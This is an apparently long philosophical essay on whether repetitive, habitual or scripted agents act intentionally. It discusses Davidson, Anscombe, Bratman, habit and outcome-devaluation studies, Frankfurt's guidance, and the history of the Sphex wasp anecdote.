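# Intentional action in scripted and repetitive agents: the roles of improvisation and memory

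## Intentional action, routines, scripts and loops

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose. Philosophers usually explain the idea with a person who acts once, for a reason she could state, as when she flips a switch to light a room or goes to the barber for a haircut. Many agents fit that description badly because they repeat themselves or follow steps fixed beforehand. A commuter drives the usual route and remembers none of it. A digger wasp runs through the same steps at the mouth of its burrow. A patient with amnesia asks a question he asked two minutes ago, a character in a video game walks the same patrol all day, and a software agent reissues a command that has just failed. Whether such agents act intentionally, and if so whether they choose to repeat themselves, depends on what intentional action is, and philosophers disagree about that.

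### Doing something and having something happen

If a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles him, he has not raised it. Wittgenstein turned this contrast into a puzzle by asking what remains when we subtract the fact that a person's arm went up from the fact that she raised it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, this puzzle became the usual starting point for the philosophy of action.

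The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a similar contrast using spilt coffee. A man may spill his coffee intentionally. If he intentionally empties the cup but believes it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, although he did not spill coffee intentionally. If somebody jogs his hand, the spill is not his action. Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description.

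The phrase "under some description" matters because whether someone acted intentionally can't be answered until the description is specified. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, these are three descriptions of one movement, and she acted intentionally only under the first two. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally.

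### Davidson: reasons as causes

Davidson's account of intentional action is the best-known version of the causal theory of action. He held that to give a person's reason for an action is to cite a desire or other favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called this pair of mental states the primary reason and claimed that it causes the action.

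Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, including A. I. Melden, objected to that addition. They argued that causes and effects must be logically independent, but a driver signals a turn intentionally only if she wants or intends to signal one. The reply is that the logical connection holds between descriptions of the events, so the events themselves can still be cause and effect. For example, the sun can cause a burn even though the burn counts as a sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it.

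The positive argument uses cases in which an agent has more reasons than she acts on. Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus could sell him. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If Larry in fact went for the haircut, something has to make that true, and Davidson proposes that the desire for a haircut, not the desire for soda, caused him to go. Some philosophers who reject the causal theory say it is enough that Larry would have stayed at home if Gus had not been cutting hair, and they attribute that fact to Larry's purposes instead of to causes.

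Davidson himself raised the standard difficulty for the causal theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they caused his hand to open, yet he did not let go intentionally. The causal theory must therefore require that the desire and belief cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that means. One proposal requires that an intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Another requires the mental states to go on guiding the movement while it lasts. If the rope had turned out to be sticky, a man letting go on purpose would have adjusted, but the climber's fingers would have opened just the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy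 reports no agreed solution.

The causal theory does not require novelty. The thousandth performance of a routine can be intentional on the same terms as the first, provided that the agent's desire and belief cause it in the right way on that occasion. But routines still raise two problems. First, a person who does the same thing every day usually still has a good reason for it, so we can cite that reason, much as with Larry's cream soda, even on days when the clock or the sight of the kettle causes the action. Second, if a man who lets go on purpose differs from the climber because he guides his movements, then an agent who moves identically whatever the rope is like begins to resemble the climber.

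### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) started from the agent's own understanding of what she is doing. In *Intention*, she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The agent can refuse the question. If she is leaning on a doorbell and says "I didn't know I was ringing it", she was not ringing it intentionally. The same holds if she knows it only because she heard the bell and worked out that she must be the one pressing it. An agent who answers "for no particular reason", however, accepts the question but has little to say in reply. Anscombe allowed such answers, though she thought that if nobody ever gave any other kind, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

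Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking why, the answers are that he is operating a pump, that he is supplying a house with water, and that he means to kill the people inside, since the water is poisoned. Each answer gives a wider description under which he acts intentionally, and together they form an order of means and ends. Anscombe insisted that he need not think through this order before he acts. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, make the same point with a cook who reaches for another onion while making a risotto. She need not first think "I need an onion for the risotto". As she reaches, she knows without watching herself that this is part of making the risotto. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. Kalis and Ometto use it to explain that the climber fails Anscombe's test because he finds out, as a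 bystander might, that his hand is opening.

Davidson thought that an agent can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. A man pressing hard on his pen may be intentionally making ten carbon copies. He knows that he is trying to make them, but not whether the bottom sheets are taking the ink. This is a good example against the claim that an agent must know her action under every description under which it is intentional. It does less damage to the weaker claim, which Davidson himself accepted, that she must know what she is doing under some description, since the man knows that he is writing.

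Anscombe's test concerns the current performance. The agent has to know what she is doing and what it is for, and she can know that without remembering any earlier occasion. But "asking what day it is" and "asking again what day it is" are different descriptions of an action. The patient with amnesia can say why he is asking, but if someone says "Why are you asking *again*?", he will sincerely answer that he did not know he had asked before. By Anscombe's test, his asking is intentional, but his repeating the question is not.

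### Bratman: plans and policies

Davidson's early work and Anscombe's book both take acting intentionally, rather than intending to do something later, as the basic case. Michael Bratman's planning theory begins with intentions for the future. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that people are "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do and then arrange other things around it. Someone who likes two holiday resorts equally well picks one, stops deliberating and books a hotel. Her desires could not have settled the choice, since they were evenly balanced.

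Intentions in this role must meet stricter demands than desires. A man can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing he can't do both. But it would be a mistake to intend both, because no plan that included both could succeed if his beliefs are true. Intentions also have to be fairly stable, or nobody could coordinate around them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stresses that people often keep an earlier intention without deliberating about whether to reconsider it. They have habits of reconsidering some things and not others.

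Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Each is hard to hit, so trying for both is a sensible strategy. He hits the first by skill, in just the way he was trying to, and so he hits it intentionally. If he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying just as hard for that one. But he knew that he could not hit both, so having both intentions would make him irrational, and he is not. Bratman concludes that to do something intentionally a person must intend something, though not necessarily that very thing.

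The planning theory has a natural place for repetition in what Bratman calls policies, such as the policy of exercising once a week. A policy is a general intention that a person can carry out many times. It differs from an intention to do something on one occasion, much as intending to walk home tonight differs from intending that one walk home as a practice, a contrast that another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws. Someone with a policy may repeat herself for years without deciding anything new, and her repetition is then an achievement of planning. The price is that something has to last from one performance to the next. An agent whose plans vanish at the end of each performance cannot have a policy in Bratman's sense, although each performance might still pass Davidson's test or Anscombe's. (Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that policies need any special state of mind. On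 his view the same rational requirements govern a general intention with many instances and a single long action with many steps, so a lifetime of weekly exercise raises no new problem beyond that of making an omelette.)

### Starting from simpler agents

All three accounts take adult human beings as their model, a choice that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces back to Aristotle. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. A cat stalking a bird is doing something in a sense in which a fire burning a log is not, but the cat cannot answer "Why?" and has no policies. A theory based on people lets us describe what the cat lacks but little else about its agency. Other philosophers first ask what the least demanding conditions are for behaviour to count as an agent's own, and then ask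 what human beings have in addition.

O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, distinguishes purposeful behaviour from intentional agency. Purposeful behaviour has a structure such that some events belong to it and others interrupt it. It does not require a purpose in mind: a person who whistles at work, or scratches out a rival's eyes in a photograph, may have none. O'Brien imagines a bee whose behaviour is purposeful in this sense. It keeps trying to fly toward nectar despite abundant evidence that it cannot get through, a rigidity like that of the digger wasp. O'Brien takes this rigidity as a reason to doubt that the bee is an intentional agent. But she notes that people with compulsions also repeat themselves inflexibly and still count as intentional agents. She therefore requires a capacity for flexible behaviour, which an agent may fail to exercise.

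That seems right, and it means that one stretch of rigid behaviour shows little about an agent until an observer knows what else the agent can do. A little randomness is not enough to give an agent control, either. O'Brien imagines a computer that has a built-in, desire-like state and suppresses it with a probability of 80 per cent. Its designer has not settled what it will do, but she still doubts that the computer itself controls the result. She suggests, much more tentatively, that intentional agents must also have experiences, so that there is something it is like to be them, and she grants that some artificial agents might seem to be counterexamples.

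Going lower also has a drawback. As O'Brien says, a category wide enough to include both bees and adult humans would support few interesting generalisations about its members.

### The same coffee, four ways

The phrase "scripted or repetitive" covers at least four conditions, each of which can occur without the others. Suppose a woman, Ines, makes the same coffee every morning at seven, with two spoonfuls from the same tin, in the same blue cup.

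Suppose first that she decides afresh each day. She looks at the tea, thinks about the morning ahead, and chooses coffee because she likes it better. A camera above the stove would record three hundred mornings that look alike, and the repetition consists only in this outward likeness. A routine, in this neutral sense, is any sequence that an agent performs in much the same way on many occasions, whatever produces it.

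Ines may also reach for the coffee tin without deciding to, simply because she has come into the kitchen. This is habit, a learned disposition to respond to a familiar situation without deliberating. Kalis and Ometto report that psychologists often define habit more narrowly, as a response that is triggered directly by a cue and does not adjust to short-term changes in what the person wants. Their example is a runner who reaches for her shoes at nine o'clock although she injured her knee the day before. Similarly, Ines opens the tin at one minute past seven although she has a blood test today and must not drink coffee. Kalis and Ometto prefer a wider definition that includes skilled and flexible habits. Philosophers dispute whether people who act from habit act for reasons at all.

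A script is a sequence that someone fixes in advance. Ines takes a job in a café where a card above the machine gives the weight of the coffee, the number of seconds and the cup. On her first morning she reads the card line by line and makes one coffee. She has repeated nothing, has no habit yet and is paying close attention, but she is following a script exactly. She could also have written the card herself, for use on mornings when she is half asleep. Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows how a script differs from a record. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the basket does not match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it does not match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. The card in the café is like the shopper's list, and the film from the camera in her kitchen is like the detective's.

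Finally, Ines may have no alternative to making coffee. The shops may be shut and the house may have nothing to drink except the water already in the kettle with the coffee. Or the cupboard may be full, but she has a compulsion to make coffee that she cannot resist. Both are cases of confinement, the inability to do anything else, whether because of her surroundings or her own psychology. Confinement leaves open why she makes the coffee. If she likes coffee and would have made it even with a full cupboard and no compulsion, her liking may explain what she does, and the lack of alternatives may explain nothing. Davidson held that whether an agent does something intentionally still depends on the agent, even if an outside force would have produced the same result anyway.

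Actual cases mix these conditions. A commuter has a habit but could take another road, while a simple video game character follows a script it cannot leave. Any of the four may also go with a loop, a series in which each performance leads back to the start of the next. If Ines finishes her coffee, forgets that she has had it, sees the empty cup and begins again, she is in a loop. A host who keeps refilling her guests' cups all afternoon is also in a loop, but she intends to be, a difference that someone watching only the cups could not detect.

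### Four questions about a repeating agent

A man forgets that he told a dinner guest a story last month and tells it to her again. He tells the story on purpose, but because he has forgotten the first time, he neither chooses to repeat it nor repeats it on purpose. She may still blame him for repeating it if she thinks he ought to keep track of what he tells people. By contrast, Ines in the café knows that each coffee is the same as the last and makes it the same on purpose, but whoever wrote the card chose that they should all be the same.

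Blame can also colour the verdict on intention. Bratman allows that an interest in holding people responsible shapes which actions we call intentional, and he counts it a merit of his theory that this interest need not distort what we say about their states of mind. That is one more reason to ask the following questions one at a time:

1. Is the single performance intentional?
2. Is the repeating intentional?
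3. Does the agent choose to repeat?
4. Is the agent answerable for it?

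## Habit: automatic behaviour and reasons for acting

On the morning of her blood test, Ines opens the coffee tin although she knows that she must not drink coffee. It is hard to say whether she opens it on purpose. The doubt spreads to mornings when coffee is exactly what she wants, because she opens the tin in just the same way then. A short argument turns this doubt into a general conclusion:

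1. An action is intentional only if the agent's reasons (her desires, beliefs or intentions) cause it.
2. Familiar cues trigger habitual behaviour, whatever the agent currently wants.
3. So the agent's reasons do not cause habitual behaviour.
4. So habitual behaviour is not intentional.

If the argument is sound, people do very little intentionally. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction: Habitual Action, Automaticity, and Control*, cite William James's guess that at least 99% of human activity is automatic and habitual. Even if the true figure were half that, nearly half of what people do would be habitual.

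Kalis and Ometto illustrate the problem with a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and, without thinking, marched away in perfect formation. At their home base, marching in formation was part of being a good soldier. In Cuba it undermined their goal of staying undercover. Even if the march in Cuba was a mistake, the problem also affects the marching at home. If the cue of falling in with other soldiers explains the marching in Cuba, it presumably explains the marching at home too, and then the soldiers' reasons explain neither.

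We can't tell from the story what caused the marching, because nobody knows what the soldiers would have done if their goals had been different. Psychologists can test this for simpler behaviour.

### Making the reward unwanted

The method is called outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains an animal or a person to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food. She then takes the lever away and makes the food unwanted, either by letting the subject eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When she brings the lever back, she delivers no food. A rat that presses to get the food should now press less, but if the sight of the lever triggers the pressing, the rat should press as much as before. The experimenter withholds the food because tasting it again might be enough to make the rat stop, and she wants to know whether the rat can use what it has already learned.

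In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then devalued the pellets by pairing them with nausea. When tested, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Long practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. This effect has been harder to produce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which changes in training had no significant effect on people's sensitivity to devaluation.

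Stress seemed to have a clearer effect. Schwabe and Wolf (2010), in *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits over goal-directed action*, recruited 68 students and excluded 17 who disliked one of the foods. The remaining 51 clicked on symbols on a screen to receive drinks through thin tubes. One symbol delivered a millilitre of chocolate milk half the time, and another delivered orange juice equally often. Each appeared beside an alternative that never delivered either drink. After 225 trials, some with water for comparison, the students ate as much chocolate pudding or as many oranges as they liked. They then rated the matching drink as much less pleasant, while their ratings of the other drink stayed about the same.

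Next, 28 of the students held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an unfriendly experimenter watched and filmed them. The other 23 used warm water and nobody watched. Twenty-five minutes later, all the students returned to the symbols, but clicking no longer brought chocolate milk or orange juice. The unstressed students clicked less often for the drink they no longer wanted (p < 0.001 for the drop). The stressed students clicked for it about as often as for the drink they still liked (p = 0.79 for the difference). Among the stressed students, those whose cortisol, a stress hormone, had risen more tended to click more for the unwanted drink (correlation of 0.57). The effect showed mainly in the first fifteen trials of each kind, after which everyone chose at random.

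When Schwabe and Wolf asked afterwards which symbol went with which drink, the stressed students did about as well as the others, so forgetting does not explain the result. These students had also said they no longer much liked the drink, but they clicked its symbol anyway. Schwabe and Wolf suggest that stress had weakened the students' ability to hold back a practised response. In an earlier experiment, *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans* (2009), they had applied the stress before training instead, and the unwanted clicking lasted into the third block of fifteen trials. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports brain recordings in which, under stress, neural signals representing the outcome became weaker and those representing the response became stronger. Both changes were associated with more habitual responding.

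However, these experiments may not show that the students were acting without a goal. Buabang, Boddez and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*, repeated the 2010 experiment with Wolf as a co-author, but added a bad-tasting substance to one drink. This time, stressed participants responded to the change in the drink's value. One explanation is that stress produces habitual behaviour only under certain conditions. Another is that the original students had a different goal. They may have wanted something sweet to calm themselves, and chocolate milk could still serve that purpose for someone full of chocolate pudding. Nobody had told them that the drinks had stopped. The new experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and its strict exclusion rules left only 68 of the 158 people who completed it in the analysis.

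The design of the 2010 task gives some support to the idea of a different goal. Both symbols in a pair delivered peppermint tea equally often, so a student who was merely tired of chocolate lost nothing by clicking the chocolate symbol. The experiment is therefore a weaker example of people acting against everything they intend than it first appears. The lecture notes *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes* use it as such an example, but they also cite a better one, a study in a cinema. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more than people with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. Having to chew popcorn they disliked gave them a reason to stop. Still, they may have wanted something to do with their hands. A devaluation test shows that behaviour does not depend on the goal the experimenter has spoiled, but it does not show whether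 the behaviour serves another goal.

### Earlier intentions and present control

Behaviour triggered by a cue can still depend on the agent's intentions. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, gives the example of sprinters, who leave the blocks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the starting shot. A person takes about 300 to 500 milliseconds to become conscious of a sound, so a sprinter starts before she could consciously hear the shot and form an intention to run. But before the shot, she did intend to run as soon as it came. Lumer calls this a distal intention, one formed ahead of time, as opposed to a proximal intention, which starts the action on the spot. He defines automatic behaviour partly by the absence of a proximal intention, so the sprinter's start is automatic by his definition even though she plainly does it on purpose.

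Many habits have a similar history. A runner who reaches for her shoes at nine o'clock first did so because she wanted to run, and she may have set out to make it a habit. We could say that her original intention still causes the reaching, through the habit it produced. With this reply, we can keep the causal theory and hold that an action triggered by a cue can still be done for a reason.

It does not cover every habit, though. The lecture notes describe someone who eats chocolate after a meal as a rare treat and ends up eating it every evening out of habit. He never intended to form the habit, so no such intention explains tonight's chocolate. Even a habit formed on purpose can outlive the purpose. The notes also describe someone who trained himself to exercise when the alarm rings and now lives with a partner who sleeps later. Although he wants above all not to wake her, he finds himself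 exercising vigorously. His old intention explains how he came to do this, but it is odd to say that he is now carrying it out. Lumer partly agrees. He thinks naturally acquired habits are the only mechanism he examines whose results are not intentional, although he holds that people can be responsible for those results.

Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, focuses instead on the agent's control at the time. He defines habitual action as behaviour that is repeated, automatic (the agent neither deliberates nor tries), and still under the agent's control. He holds that people often act rationally from habit without acting "for reasons". He thinks philosophers have missed this because, under Davidson's influence, they treated deliberated action as the model for all rational action.

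Pollard therefore needs another account of how a habit can make sense of an action. In later work, which Bermúdez and Felletti summarise, he observes that we explain some actions by habit alone, as in "He carried straight on out of habit", without mentioning a belief or desire. He claims that such an explanation makes sense of the act by placing it in a pattern of behaviour that is part of who the person is. This is plausible for a lifelong habit of plain speaking, but Bermúdez and Felletti doubt that it holds for a habit of putting on the left sock first, which is hardly part of anyone's identity.

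If control means only that the agent could stop, too much behaviour counts as intentional. Bermúdez and Felletti report a case from the philosopher Asma in which a patient regularly visits a physiotherapist, who moves her arm up and down. The sessions are habitual and the patient could stop the movement at any moment, but the therapist is the one moving the arm. Similarly, a man might stop biting his nails if he learned that the sight disgusted his friends, even though he had never bitten them on purpose. The doctoral dissertation *Habitual Actions and Intentionality* classes habitual actions as controlled but non-intentional. This preserves the causal theory as a theory of intentional action, but it means that much competent everyday conduct is not intentional.

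### Reasons that the agent does not notice

Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly try to avoid that consequence. They hold that a person can act for a reason without thinking about it, provided that her reason unconsciously causes the act. Arpaly says the cause may embody an awareness of what is good about the act, even if the agent cannot call up that awareness in deliberation at the time. Railton compares habitual agents to fluent speakers, who follow the rules of grammar without consulting them. In the same way, an experienced driver shifts smoothly to a lower gear, and a home cook prepares a meal without a recipe. According to Bermúdez and Felletti, Railton also holds that unnoticed evaluations can produce feelings that the agent notices. For example, someone about to tell a story may sense that the topic is making her listeners uncomfortable and stop herself.

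These examples are persuasive, but they may show skill rather than habit. Christos Douskos separates the two by the kind of automaticity each involves. Habit is impulsive. It produces a practised response to a familiar situation, and the more impulsive the act, the less attention the agent pays to it. Skill is spontaneous. It enables the agent to respond to a range of situations in ways that serve her goals, and she must attend to the situation to find the right response. A driver who changes down a gear for an unexpected bend is using a skill. If she then takes the turning to her office while driving a neighbour to the airport, she is acting from habit. Railton's case for unnoticed reasons draws mostly on skill, so it gives little support to the idea that she took the office turning for a reason she did not notice. Douskos concludes that habit explains parts of human behaviour that we cannot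 explain by attributing intentions of any kind.

The line is not always sharp, because some habits are flexible within narrow limits. Bermúdez and Felletti note that a person who picks up a coffee cup out of habit adjusts her reach and grip to where the cup is, and that someone can type a familiar password with one hand or two. Railton and Arpaly could therefore argue that their view covers some habitual acts, though not those that occur regardless of what the agent wants.

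Kalis and Ometto object even to the favourable cases. They ask how anyone could know that the unconscious reasons are there. If we postulate them exactly where we already feel that behaviour is intentional, we explain nothing. Their main objection concerns deviant causes, such as the nervousness that loosened the climber's grip. To exclude such cases, Railton says that the unconscious process must be "of the right kind". But causal theorists usually say that the climber's case lacks practical reasoning, a plan for reaching the goal, or the agent's treating her desire as a reason. Railton's habitual agents do not deliberate or endorse their reasons as reasons, and they are unaware of being moved by them. Railton has therefore given up the features that would distinguish the driver's smooth gear change from the climber's slip.

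This objection works against only some causal theories. A theorist who requires the agent's mental states to go on guiding the movement can still distinguish the driver from the climber, since the driver would have changed gear differently on a steeper hill. Such guidance does not require deliberation. Bermúdez and Felletti similarly conclude that the causal theorist has to give up the claims that deliberation, or a belief about means, must guide every action done for a reason, and that neither claim was essential to the theory. But a habit that continues after its goal has gone is not guided by that goal, so this reply accounts for the gear change but not for the soldiers in Cuba.

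### Knowing what one is doing

Kalis and Ometto prefer to drop the assumption that reasons are causes that come before the action. They instead use Anscombe's test of whether the agent knows, as she acts, what she is doing and why. On this view, practical reasoning consists in understanding what one is doing as a means to something else. The agent need not be thinking about this connection as she acts, since people know many things they are not currently thinking about.

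The test implies, surprisingly, that the runner with the injured knee is reaching for her shoes intentionally, even though she decided yesterday not to run. If someone asks why she is reaching for them, she can answer "I'm going for a run". She may be startled when she remembers her knee, but she is not startled to learn that she is reaching for her shoes. Ines is also acting intentionally if she can say that she is opening the tin to make coffee. On this view, psychologists who find that people's earlier intentions predict their habitual behaviour badly have shown that the behaviour may conflict with a plan, but not that the agent lacks a reason while she acts.

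Kalis and Ometto are more cautious about the soldiers. They suspect that the men did not know they were marching in formation, in which case they were not doing so intentionally. Some critics think this is wrong. Bermúdez and Felletti describe a driver who means to visit a friend but keeps to his usual route home. They count this slip as an intentional action because a habit guides it, and they doubt that a follower of Anscombe can agree.

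An obvious reply is that the driver is intentionally driving the car but not intentionally missing the turn. Santiago Amaya thinks this isn't enough. In his view, the driver is also intentionally driving home by the usual route, though he would have preferred not to, because he let the habit guide him. But if we asked the driver why he was in the left-hand lane, he would say "I'm going to see my friend", which shows that he does not understand himself to be driving home. The runner does understand herself to be going for a run. Both have slipped, but she has briefly returned to her old goal, while he has kept his new goal and taken the wrong road. Anscombe's test marks a real difference here, and it seems better to say that the driver is going home by mistake than to call every act guided by habit intentional.

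The more serious worry is whether we should believe the answers. People often confabulate, which means they sincerely give false explanations. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among identical pairs of stockings and explained their choice by the quality of the pair, when the position of the stockings had influenced them. The philosopher Michael Brownstein thinks habitual agents typically cannot explain correctly why they act. He adds the example of players who run to catch a falling object and say that it is falling at a constant speed when it is accelerating.

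Kalis and Ometto reply that these people know what they are doing and are wrong about something else. The player knows that he is running to that spot to catch the object. He has a false theory about how it falls, something he could know only through observation. The shoppers knew that they were picking the pair they thought best, as the experimenters had asked. They were mistaken about the quality of the stockings and about what had swayed them, but a bad reason can still be someone's reason for acting.

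This answers the two examples well but is less convincing as a general defence. Kalis and Ometto define intentional action partly by the agent's own understanding of it, which leaves no room for her to be wrong about which of the things she does are means to which ends. We would most expect such errors in habitual behaviour. Ines has opened the tin to make coffee so many times that she would answer "to make coffee" whether or not she had any such aim this morning. Kalis and Ometto require that she be able to answer while she acts, but the question could prompt her to supply the usual purpose.

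We can check her answer against what she does next. If she is opening the tin to make coffee, she should look for another packet when she finds it empty, and put the tin back if she remembers the blood test. If she instead fills the cup with water and stirs it, she probably made up her answer to explain a habit. Followers of Anscombe do not define intention by such tests, but they can still use them as evidence. Schwabe and Wolf had only the behavioural half of this evidence. They tested what the students knew about the symbols, but did not ask a student in the middle of a click what she was clicking for.

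### Choosing from habit

Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, thinks that the habits discussed so far, in which the agent acts without making a choice, leave out an important kind. His example is a university department that gets into the habit of appointing its own graduates. Its members consciously choose each time, but they have stopped considering the merits of outsiders.

Owens's main examples are Chris and Sarah. Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that nearly everyone is naked. He has to decide what to do, thinks "I don't go naked in public", and keeps his trunks on. At a party, an author asks Sarah what she thought of a chapter she disliked. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him, tactfully, that she had reservations. Owens stipulates that neither sees anything good in acting this way on this occasion. They don't weigh the options, and if they did, they would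 find nothing in favour of what they do. Still, they choose, and what they do seems plainly intentional.

Owens argues that habits depend on reasons differently from policies, which are general intentions of the kind Bratman describes. The argument responds to the natural suggestion that Chris and Sarah are following policies. Someone adopts a policy of running every lunchtime for reasons that favour the whole pattern, such as living longer. If she learns that running is more likely to give her a seizure, and sees no other reason to run, it no longer makes sense for her to run on the grounds that it is her policy. A habit need not have had any such reason behind it. A man may walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he has a habit of walking daily. No single reason supported all the walks, so losing any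 one of those reasons does not undermine the habit.

According to Owens, such an act is not a mere reflex, because the agent controls it in a different way. Sarah's judgement about whether to tell the truth on this occasion does not control what she does, because in acting from habit she lets the habit block that judgement. But she would not let it do so if she thought truthfulness worthless. She is free because her view of the habit governs whether she acts from it. Owens requires that the agent could value the habit for its own sake and that she acquired it through repeated choices. The second condition excludes the nail-biter and the man whose tongue keeps probing a gap in his teeth. Owens calls these behaviours automatic routines and agrees that they are unintentional.

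Owens's examples refute the claim that no habitual act is intentional, but partly because he picked acts in which the agent stops and thinks. Psychologists would hardly call Chris's decision a response to a cue. Owens's account also fits a habit of truthfulness better than a coffee habit. Few people value a coffee habit for its own sake, so when Ines opens the tin on an ordinary morning, the act makes sense because she sees something good in the coffee. On the morning of the blood test, she would see nothing good in it if she thought for a moment, and Owens gives no reason to say that the habit alone makes sense of what she does.

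### Several kinds of automaticity

The argument that habitual behaviour is never intentional depends on using "automatic" in several senses. The word can mean that the agent did not deliberate, that a cue triggered the behaviour, that she was not paying attention, that she could not have stopped, or that the behaviour does not depend on what she wants. Bermúdez and Felletti, drawing on work by the psychologists Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer, point out that these properties come in degrees and can occur separately. The sprinter responds to a cue without deliberating, but she does what she wants to do. A trained typist can copy a text while talking to a colleague, and can stop when the colleague asks her to.

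Most evidence that everyday behaviour is automatic is about how little people deliberate or pay attention, and how much they respond to cues. It refutes the idea that people think before everything they do on purpose, but neither Davidson's nor Anscombe's account depends on that idea. Insensitivity to goals is a more serious problem for both accounts, because if an agent would keep doing something whatever she wanted, it is hard to explain her behaviour by her reasons. But experimenters have to establish this insensitivity case by case, and the dispute over stressed students and chocolate milk shows how difficult that is even in a laboratory.

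Intending a habitual act is different from intending to repeat it. When Ines opens the tin on an ordinary morning, she does so to make coffee, not to do what she did yesterday, and she could fully explain her purpose without mentioning any other morning. She acts intentionally, but nothing yet shows that she intends to repeat herself. Chris does have the repetition in mind. He keeps his trunks on because that is what he always does, and if he forgot every earlier swim and beach, he could no longer act on that thought.

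## Flexibility: how behaviour shows that it is directed at a goal

The man who lets go of a rope on purpose differs from the frightened climber in what he would have done if the rope had been sticky. Harry Frankfurt used differences of this kind in *The Problem of Action* (1978) to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*). He explained it in terms of guidance. Behaviour is purposive if something would correct its course when a push or an obstacle threw it off, and it is the agent's own doing if the agent makes the correction. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents this idea as an alternative to causal theories of action. Guidance concerns the agent's control over a movement while it lasts, and leaves open which mental states, if any, started it.

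Frankfurt's best-known example is a spider walking across a table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the spider directly controls the movements of its legs. If someone tilts the table, it shifts its footing and keeps going. On a level table it may never have to correct its movements, but it is still guiding its legs because it would correct them if necessary. A spider blown off the edge by a draught is not walking, even though its legs may move just as much.

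The spider is a problem for the view that intentions or reasons distinguish actions from other events, since it seems to act without having either. The lecture notes raise the possibility that spiders do have intentions, and cite research on spider cognition. Either way, we can use Frankfurt's idea to recognise purposive behaviour before deciding what goes on in the creature's mind.

We do have to say which goal the behaviour is directed at. A correction brings something back toward a goal, and the same movements may correct for one goal but not for another. This matters for the most famous example of inflexible behaviour, which involves a wasp.

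### The cricket test

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

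Wooldridge compared her behaviour to a set of subroutines in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter, who quoted the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982, coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly from 1973 onward. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to illustrate a fear about free will, that humans may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

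Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back through its sources and found that Wooldridge had left out a wasp that changed her routine. Wooldridge had apparently taken the anecdote from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. They compared the wasp's routine to a set of cog-wheels, but in the same paragraph they described an American wasp that dragged her prey straight in after several trials. Wooldridge also left out the name of the original experimenter, the French naturalist Henri Fabre, so his readers could not easily check the story.

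In 1879, Fabre reported forty repeats, with the same result from every wasp he tested in that colony. He then tried another colony of the same species some distance away. After two or three trials, the first wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it in, and her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, at a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre concluded that the wasps that broke the routine were a minority. Those that kept repeating it better suited his belief that God had fixed each species' instincts.

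George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who supported Darwin, repeated the test with a single *Sphex* that hunted grasshoppers. On the first day she went back into the burrow alone four times and dragged the grasshopper in on the fifth. The next day she again took it in after the Peckhams had moved it four times. On the last day she made seven visits to the burrow before taking the grasshopper in.

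Later experimenters marked individual wasps and kept better records. G. P. Baerends worked with a related wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, which hunts caterpillars, and got up to twenty repeats before the wasps gave up the visit. In 1959 Walter Teschner confirmed that maximum, but got only three or four repeats from another species of *Ammophila*. A single wasp of a third kind repeated the visit fifteen times, then came up very fast and grabbed the caterpillar before Teschner could move it.

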